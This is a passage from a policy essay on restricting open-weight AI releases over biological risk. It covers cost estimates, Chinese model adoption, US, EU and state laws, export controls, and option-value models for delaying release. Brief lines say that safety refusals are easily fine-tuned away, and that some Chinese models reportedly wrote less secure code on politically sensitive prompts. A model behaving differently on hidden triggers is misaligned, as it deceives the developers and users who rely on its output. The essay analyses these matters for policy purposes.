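*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of what open models could save. It studies OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and that handled just under 1 per cent of the market. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned about 96 per cent of the revenue. *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (Eastwood) reports that a million tokens cost an average of $1.86 on closed models and $0.23 on open ones.

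Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. If all of them had switched, the savings would have equalled 57 to 80 per cent of OpenRouter's revenue, depending on how the researchers matched the models. For the whole market, the saving is

$$S=uM,$$

where $u$ is that percentage and $M$ is total spending. Estimates of $M$ for 2025 ranged from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, which gives savings of about $20 billion to $48 billion a year. Nagle and Yue prefer $24.8 billion, which combines the smallest market estimate with a middling value of $u$.

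That figure is a poor measure of the cost of restriction because it counts savings that customers were already missing while the open models were freely available. Their reverse calculation, which moves everyone who was using open models to closed ones, is more relevant and comes to between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

Customers may also have had good reasons not to switch. Eastwood reports that the $24.8 billion leaves out the cost of changing models, and benchmarks don't measure reliability or trust. A larger study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show how customers would respond if one model became cheaper, but it suggests that price was seldom the deciding factor.

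Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which was among the first to sign the July letter. He and Yue published both estimates, but the press focused on the larger one, which better supports the case for openness.

Even the reverse calculation is incomplete. It excludes models that people run on their own computers, custom fine-tuned versions, and any pressure that open models put on closed models' prices. On the other hand, it assumes that every open model disappears, whereas a restriction on new releases would leave the old ones in use.

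The lost savings can still be roughly compared with the biological risk. Over half a year, the reverse estimate puts them at $175 million to $615 million. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, a six-month delay would avert 250 deaths even if Greenblatt's guess were a hundred times too high. At Greenblatt's $1 million to $10 million per life, that is worth $250 million to $2.5 billion. In 2025, lost savings alone would therefore have been a weak objection to a delay that kept a dangerous ability from attackers. They are a much stronger objection if attackers could avoid the delay by downloading a foreign model.

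### How much use is Chinese

The 2025 figures are out of date. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models' share among American companies using OpenRouter was about 58 per cent in July, three times its mid-January level, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

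These shares include any closed Chinese models on the service and leave out open models from other countries. OpenRouter also attracts people who like to switch between models, so Chinese models probably have a smaller share of the whole market. American companies still earn far more direct revenue from their models, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out.

Downloads show the same trend. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House committees' report, puts Chinese models at 41 per cent of downloads from the leading site over the previous year. Developers had built more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Download counts measure use only roughly, because a company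 may download a model once and run it for a year, or download several that it never uses.

The House inquiry gives a better idea of what individual companies would lose if they had to stop using Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into significant use. It estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

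Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on an open-weight base model from Moonshot. Building on an open model lets a small company compete with OpenAI without paying to train a large model from scratch. Without Moonshot's model, Anysphere would have to buy from a competitor or find another open model that is nearly as good.

### What a government gains from holding the weights

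A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it regardless of what the developer or the developer's government later decides. Anthropic's sudden shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June made this independence more valuable. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments might learn from the episode not to build their future on American AI. With its own copy, a government can also adapt the model to a local language, test it without the developer watching, and keep official data inside the country.

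Switzerland has gone further than most countries towards independence in AI. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained themselves. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so that other researchers could check what went into the model. But its largest version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models, and the team trained it on NVIDIA chips, so Switzerland still depends on a foreign company for the hardware.

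Singapore took a cheaper approach. Its national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and has based several versions on foreign open models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, since November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Being able to switch between suppliers gives Singapore some protection. If all of them stopped releasing open models, it could keep using its existing models but would struggle to match newer ones.

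Foreign open weights give a country only partial independence, because it can keep using the current version but has no guarantee of getting the next one. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage even if it never deliberately uses that leverage. The same reasoning applies to a country that relies on American models, open or closed.

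A government that inspects every number in a model may still not learn what its developers trained it on or how it will behave in every situation. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to research cited by the committees, some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A buyer who tested only ordinary requests would miss this.

### Whether American restraint helps China

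Opponents of restriction often argue that if American companies stop publishing strong models, Chinese companies will take over the field. To a large extent they already have. In the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. No American law caused this, since leading American companies chose to sell access to their models instead of publishing them.

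Restrictions could leave a business or government that wants to run a strong model on its own computers with fewer American choices, perhaps none. Nagle warns in Eastwood's article that poorer countries will turn to open models, and that American influence may shrink if China is the only supplier.

*Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, suggests that wide use of open models may give China advantages that closed American models can't easily match. Its main example is cheap AI in factories, which produces data for improving later models. This is plausible inside China. But when a foreign company runs a downloaded model privately, the Chinese developer doesn't get the data, so popularity abroad may help China less than the argument implies.

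Chinese developers are also constrained by limited computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). If American developers had to wait six months before publishing each model, a newer Chinese generation might already be out by then. The same wait would put them at less of a disadvantage if Chinese releases were a year apart.

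Supporters of restriction reply that a rule on the most capable models would leave most releases alone. This is correct, since most models on Hugging Face are small or adapted from others, but the rule could still affect many customers because use is concentrated in a few strong models. Two DeepSeek models topped OpenRouter's ranking in November, and products such as Composer 2 depend on a strong base model.

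How much the rule would affect American developers depends on how it defines a capable model. If it covered only models stronger than any that people could already download, it would have affected them little in December 2026, because their best open model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. It would start to restrict them when an American company was about to publish the strongest open model in the world. That release would do the most for American influence, but it could also add the most to the biological risk. A fixed limit on biological ability would restrict American models sooner, even when a Chinese model with the same ability was already online.

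A joint rule between the United States and China would largely remove the worry about losing ground to Chinese developers, but it would heavily burden other countries. Singapore would get no newer base model from either country, and Switzerland would have to train a competitive one itself. The United States and China could promise these countries uninterrupted access to closed models, but after the cut-off in June, few governments would want to rely on that promise alone.

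## How laws treat weapons risk and open weights

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a blanket ban on publishing the weights of capable models, but several of their laws require developers to assess risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The American laws impose much the same requirements whether or not a developer publishes the weights.

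| Text | Where weapons risk comes in | Treatment of open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | First example of a dangerous ability, section 3(k)(i) | A consultation and report, section 4.6 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | First kind of "critical harm", section 22602(g)(1)(A) | No exemption; duties extend to altered copies | Vetoed in September 2024 |
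| California SB 53 (2025) | First kind of "catastrophic risk", section 22757.11(c)(1)(A) | No exemption and no extra duty | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Same wording as SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Recital 110 and the Code of Practice | Partial exemption, article 53(2), which stops at systemic risk | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 |
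| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Nowhere; it covers cyber ability | Voluntary review | In force |

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the harm it could help people do. Section 3(k) covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The others were powerful automated hacking and evading human control.

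A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in a 2023 commentary for CNAS that the order included this clause because anyone could easily train refusals away. The definition was sensible for open weights because it depended on what a model could do without its safeguards.

Section 4.2(a) required companies only to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. A company could report alarming results and still publish the weights. For open weights, section 4.6 required only a consultation and a report, which NTIA delivered in 2024.

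Section 4.2(b) set temporary thresholds for reporting, based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The general threshold was $10^{26}$, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data, counted in tokens or, for a DNA model, nucleotides. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, which gives roughly $2.2\times10^{24}$ operations. That is 22 times the biological threshold but only about a forty-fifth of the general one.

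President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Arc released Evo 2 the following month. California's current law has no equivalent threshold and covers only models "designed for generality of output", so it excludes pure sequence models of any size.

### SB 1047 and the open developers' objection

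California's legislature went much further with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Section 22603(c) would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, which included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon.

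Developers of open models objected that they couldn't meet these duties because they would have to answer for what strangers did to their models. Their objection was reasonable under the early text. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude" hazardous abilities, taking into account later modifications by others. No developer could confidently do that for every future version of a downloadable model.

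Lawmakers softened SB 1047 before they passed it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the standard became reasonable care, so developers would not have had to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but section 22602(k) limited this to copies "controlled by a developer", which left out copies on other people's computers.

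Part of the objection still applied, because the bill's duty of reasonable care still covered copies that other people had altered, including by "removing safeguards". Someone who spent more than $10 million and used at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model, with their own duties. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible. The biology start-up in METR's example, which retrains an open model and publishes the result, would probably have fallen below that level.

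An open developer could have met the bill's standard of reasonable care for many models by filtering the training data, testing the effects of malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and publishing the weights if the results were reassuring. But if a model had dangerous biological knowledge and its only safeguard was refusals that users could remove, the bill would probably have forced its developer to withhold the weights, as some of the bill's supporters presumably wanted.

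Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Biological sequence models are a good example.

### California and New York now

A year later, Newsom signed California's SB 53 (2025), which relies on disclosure instead. It also covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first kind of contribution it lists is "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

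Section 22757.12 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the day they deploy a new model. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because section 22757.11(e) defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying". The law requires developers to describe how they protect weights from theft only if the weights are "unreleased".

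The duty to report serious incidents within 15 days gives Californians less protection when a model is open. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that can't see how people use its model may never discover one.

SB 53 also writes a version of marginal risk into law. Section 22757.11(c)(2)(A) excludes the risk from information already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", unless the public source is itself a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites but not a rival's chatbot. Meta justified releasing Code World Model by showing that other open models were at least as capable, an argument that wouldn't qualify for this exclusion. SB 1047 was looser because it let a developer cite any source except a model large enough for the bill to cover, so a smaller open model might have counted.

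The words "substantially similar form" are open to dispute. The exclusion clearly covers a model that recites a published protocol. A model that works out why a particular experiment failed may be drawing on published facts, but the user could not have found that answer in print.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and exclusion (New York State Senate, text of the amended law). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. She wanted to bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York is stricter than California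 on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A proposed second version of the law would add independent, state-licensed audits and might limit developers' computing resources (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports all three states' approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules.

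### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws with an exemption for open models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model (Article 53(2)). They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, and as Constantin points out, new frontier models usually fall into that category. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has the abilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk, whether open or closed, to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

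None of those articles mentions weapons. Recital 110, which helps explain the law but creates no duty, lists CBRN risks and the ways "barriers to entry can be lowered". The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Code's treatment of safeguards matters more for open weights. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and suit the way the developer distributes the model. Refusals in a downloadable model would be unlikely to meet that standard if anyone can train them away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code emphasises safeguards before release and warnings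 to people who build on those models.

Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act, but can show compliance in another way. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is useful against open weights only before publication or in the first few hours after it.

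China's domestic AI laws focus on issues other than weapons risk. Özcan and colleagues report that the country's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

### Federal testing and the September accord

The federal government has shifted its focus from biological risks to hacking. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a classified test to decide which models it covers, based only on their cyber abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service warns that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

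A model with alarming biology scores but ordinary hacking ability could therefore go unreviewed. As of September, outsiders couldn't check the details because the framework behind the review was confidential. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Google, Microsoft and xAI had separately agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

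Mandatory testing remains a proposal. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted it by July. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are* (2026) reported that states have kept legislating despite Trump's warnings.

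On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI). The accord has four layers: internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats during training and deployment.

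Federal policy therefore addresses biological risk again, but only through a promise. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. An auditor could usefully check whether controls work before an open release, but most of the controls on a company's own service stop protecting people once users can run the model elsewhere.

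### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for federal law in June. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Independent evaluators would review the results.

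Anthropic thinks there should be "a way to block or deter deployment" of very dangerous models. One option it offers would let a government agency act if an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, such as making it go to court first.

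The proposal has no separate rule for open weights, and its remedies suit closed models better. An agency that judges a model "as deployed" may act too late if thousands of people have already downloaded it. The system card describing the tests is due when the developer deploys the model, so the agency might not see it any earlier. To work for open weights, the proposal would need to require a waiting period between the test results and publication of the weights, and the agency would have to judge models without the safeguards that users can remove.

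The June framework's financial thresholds create another gap. They would exempt a capable model from a developer with low revenue and modest research spending, even if its weights were as dangerous as those of a covered model. In July, however, Amodei called for testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on ability may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

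### What export controls can reach

American export law can control model weights that a company has not published. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule did not cover published weights, and in May the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

The law provides little control over weights once a developer has published them without restrictions. Section 734.7 of the export regulations generally excludes published technology and software from their scope. Section 744.4 requires a licence to send items to someone the exporter knows will use them for chemical or biological weapons, but it has little effect here because a developer who posts a file for everyone has no particular recipient in mind.

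Khawam argues that export controls can still work at chokepoints such as advanced chips, unpublished weights, and perhaps access to closed services. The Commerce Department tried to control access in June, when it demanded licences for foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but it is unclear whether using a model on an American server counts as an export. Export controls also can't directly restrict weights that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China.

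### One model under each regime

Suppose a large American company wants to publish an 816-billion-parameter model, the size of Muse Spark Open. Before adding safeguards, the company found that the model might substantially help someone carry out a biological attack. It has since trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The parameter count isn't enough to determine which laws apply. If all 816 billion parameters were used for every token, training would pass California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations after about 20 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If this model used 40 billion, it would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 417 trillion to reach California's. It could easily be covered by the EU's law but not by California's.

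The table assumes that training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and that the company also meets the financial thresholds.

| Regime | What the company would have to do | Could the regime stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, if still in force | Report its test results and how it protects the weights | No |
| SB 1047, if enacted | Test for the effects of modification and take reasonable care over altered copies | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained |
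| SB 53 | Follow its own safety framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment | Only if its own framework rules publication out |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, and register with the state | Probably only on the same ground |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its systemic risks | Yes, in the EU |
| Order 14409 | Nothing about biology; it may offer the model for cyber review | No |
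| September accord | Set up the four layers of control, if it signed | No |
| Anthropic's framework, if enacted | Publish test results and hire an independent evaluator | Possibly, but perhaps too late |

SB 53 lets the company decide what counts as high risk and whether refusals trained into the weights are enough of a safeguard. If the company's framework forbids publishing a high-risk model unless safeguards reduce the risk, California can fine it for ignoring that rule. But the company can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The main legal limit on its judgement is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about the risk.

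The EU is the hardest place to publish this model. A company that followed the Code would have to show that its safeguards withstand fine-tuning. A high refusal rate would not be enough evidence, because others have removed refusals so easily. The company could then release the model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It could withhold the model from Europe, but Europeans could still download a copy that somebody else had posted.

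### Deleting the CBRN criterion

Most of these laws would cover the same companies and models without the CBRN criterion, because they decide coverage by computing power, cost or revenue. The clear exception is the 2023 order's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, which would have had no purpose without that criterion. The order could still have kept its general definition, which also included hacking and loss of control, and its consultation on open weights.

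Removing the weapons clause would change SB 53 more than the law's structure suggests, because only that clause covers a model that advises a person. The other two kinds of catastrophic risk are crimes, including cyberattacks, that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and escape from human control. Without the weapons clause, SB 53 would be almost entirely about models acting on their own, and it would not cover a criminal who used an open model as an adviser while breaking into a hospital's network. The exclusion for public information would also lose nearly all its use, because a developer could hardly excuse an autonomous attack by showing that the instructions were online. New York's law would change in the same way.

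SB 1047 would have been less affected, because it covered models that gave "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A release ban could therefore still have applied to an open model that helped human hackers.

If the law stopped counting CBRN weapons as a risk, models in Europe would still lose the open-source exemption at the same systemic-risk threshold, and the Code would still require tests for the other three dangers. A developer whose only worrying result concerned biology could release its model much more easily. Order 14409 would not change, nor would the January 2025 export rule if it were still in force, because neither depends on CBRN weapons.

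Some proposals could substitute another danger for biological misuse. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 policy paper on biological risk from Chinese open models, recommends most of its measures only if the US government first finds the risk unacceptable. Its author says the same measures would work for cyberattacks. Without biological risk, Anthropic's framework would keep its rules for developers, but they would test for three risks instead of four. The framework would lose the main AI-related reason for its long list of biological defences, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling respirators, though Anthropic also recommends these against natural outbreaks.

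## Irreversibility when the biological risk is uncertain

Tests on a new model may leave its developer unsure whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. The fourth premise of the biological argument, that nobody can undo a release, might then tip the decision toward withholding the weights, because the developer could still publish them later. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this kind of reasoning holds, using forests and roads as examples.

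### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict the activity that causes it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. Henry proved that planners who compare options by replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

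The method goes wrong because it ignores what the planner could do with later evidence. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having used it too, and restates the 1974 result for a landowner who can develop a site now or decide later. Let $X$ be the future payoff from developing the land and $Y$ the future payoff from preserving it. The option value is

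$$E[\max(X,Y)]-\max(E[X],E[Y]),$$

where $E$ means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning the payoffs and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect by choosing in advance. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if nothing the owner could learn would change the choice.

### Release now or wait a year

A developer could apply the same reasoning to a model's weights. Suppose it can publish them now, or wait a year for a better laboratory study of biological uplift. Only the next two years matter, because newer models will have replaced this one by the end of them. Public weights bring a benefit of $B$ a year. The model is seriously dangerous with probability $p$, in which case public weights also cause an expected harm of $H$ a year. For illustration, let $B$ be \$1 billion and $H$ be \$10 billion.

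Publishing now is worth $2(B-pH)$, and never publishing is worth zero. The two are tied when $p=B/H$, which is 10 per cent.

If the study always gives the right answer, a developer that waits loses the first year's benefit and then publishes only if the model is safe. Waiting is therefore worth $(1-p)B$. It beats publishing now when $(1-p)B>2(B-pH)$, or

$$p>\frac{B}{2H-B}.$$

With these figures, the threshold is one in nineteen, or 5.3 per cent. At 10 per cent, publishing now and never publishing are both worth nothing on balance, while waiting is worth \$900 million. Between 5.3 and 10 per cent, publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better than either.

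Irreversibility explains the whole gap between those two percentages. If the developer could recall the weights, it could publish them immediately and withdraw them after a bad result. Waiting would then be better only if the expected harm in the first year exceeded the benefit, which happens above 10 per cent.

### Weak studies and rival releases

Real studies make mistakes. Let $s$ be the chance that the study raises an alarm about a dangerous model, and $f$ the chance that it raises one about a safe model. If the developer publishes unless there is an alarm, waiting beats publishing now when

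$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{1+f}{1+s}\cdot\frac{B}{H-B}.$$

An uninformative study raises alarms equally often in both cases, so $s=f$ and the threshold goes back to 10 per cent.

In the table, $f$ is 5 per cent for the two imperfect studies. One value of $s$ is the chance that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have detected a tripling of novices' odds of success, and the other is its chance of detecting a doubling.

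| Study | Publish now if $p$ is below | Wait for the study if $p$ is | Withhold whatever it finds if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5.3% | 5.3% or more | – |
| Detects 73% of dangerous models | 6.3% | 6.3% to 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Detects 36% of dangerous models | 7.9% | 7.9% to 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Uninformative | 10% | – | 10% |

In the last column, the developer would still think the model too risky after a reassuring result, so the study can't change the decision. A study as weak as the one in the third row is worth waiting for only if the developer already thinks the chance of serious danger is close to 10 per cent.

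A rival can also take the decision away. Suppose there is a probability $r$ that another company publishes an equally capable model just as the study ends. After that, the first developer's choice adds neither benefit nor harm. With a study that is always right, waiting is better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{B}{(2-r)(H-B)}.$$

An even chance of a rival release raises the threshold from 5.3 to 6.9 per cent, and a certain release raises it to 10.

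If the rival is sure to publish after only three months, the threshold is also 10 per cent, but the decision has a much smaller effect. At a 20 per cent chance of serious danger, publishing now does \$250 million of net harm before the rival's release, compared with \$1 billion over a full year. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than a year, so a year-long study of a leading model might finish too late to inform the decision about that model, though its results could still guide decisions about later ones.

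### Whether the information will arrive

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says investors should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If no information is coming, waiting has only costs. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve.

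Decisive evidence about biological risk may not arrive. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible" with existing methods.

But some important questions look answerable. Researchers could run the missing laboratory trial of trained biologists, and a larger version of Hong's trial could detect effects that the original probably missed. Unless somebody funds these studies and starts them early, a year's delay will produce little new evidence about biology.

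Where the information comes from matters too. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper assumed the owner would learn about the land whether or not anyone developed it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies the opposite case, in which people learn only by making the irreversible commitment. Open weights fall between these cases. A laboratory trial doesn't require publication, but publication would reveal how far thousands of outsiders can push a model and how many people try to misuse it. A developer can learn some of this from open models that other companies have already published.

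### Whether the choice stays open

The worked example assumes that a developer will publish the weights if the study is reassuring. In practice, the developer may have found by then that selling access is more profitable, or a government may be slow to lift a temporary restriction. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the delay becomes permanent for such reasons, the threshold for waiting rises from 5.3 to 7.7 per cent, even if the study is always right.

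Supporters of delay should therefore say when it will end. In the example, waiting always beats a permanent ban, because a developer that waits can still decide never to publish. The argument justifies renewing the delay year after year only if each extension brings new evidence that could change the decision or gives defences time to improve.

### Permanent losses from waiting

Delay can also do permanent harm. If a patient dies because a hospital lacked a better model, that death is as irreversible as one caused by a biological attack. Independent researchers who lose access to a model may abandon a project for good. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a government that acts early can't recover the money it spends, and one that waits may not be able to reverse the warming. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985)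 found that when the effects of both acting and waiting are irreversible, the best initial policy can be either stricter or more lenient as a result.

The worked example counts the first year's benefit as lost for good, which covers patients harmed during that year. It leaves out losses that continue afterwards, such as a treatment never found because a research group broke up. If waiting causes another \$1 billion of lasting losses, the threshold for preferring to wait doubles to 10.5 per cent.

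Release and delay both have some permanent effects, so calling one permanent and the other temporary doesn't settle the choice between them. The case for waiting is that the developer loses one year's benefits and can then make a better decision about later years. This case is stronger the longer a published model would go on adding risk.

### When there is no tie to break

Irreversibility makes little difference when one option is clearly better. Greenblatt guesses 100,000 deaths a year. At \$1 million per life, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, the harm $H$ is \$100 billion a year. With a benefit of \$1 billion, waiting becomes better once the chance of serious danger passes 0.5 per cent. If the guess is a hundred times too high, the harm only equals the benefit, and waiting is never better than publishing, however likely the danger is.

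An argument about irreversibility will rarely persuade people who disagree by that much about the harm. It should matter more to a developer whose own estimates leave it close to undecided between releasing and withholding a model, as OpenAI's apparently did with gpt-oss.

### Proposals for staged and tiered release

Several proposals would let developers act on this reasoning without choosing between full release and none. Staged release widens access to a model over time. Tiered release gives people different levels of access, depending on how dangerous the model is.

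In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed releasing a model in stages, first to a limited group of users on the developer's own service, then to the public on that service with monitoring, and eventually by publishing the weights. Before the weights were published, customers could fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. The stages would give defenders time to prepare, let vetted researchers examine the model's inner workings, and let the developer see how people try to misuse the model while it can still cut off their access. At every step the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

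Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. It has a commercial interest in the middle stage, because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 goes further towards a decision rule. It sorts models into three zones:

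- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if others strip out the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm.
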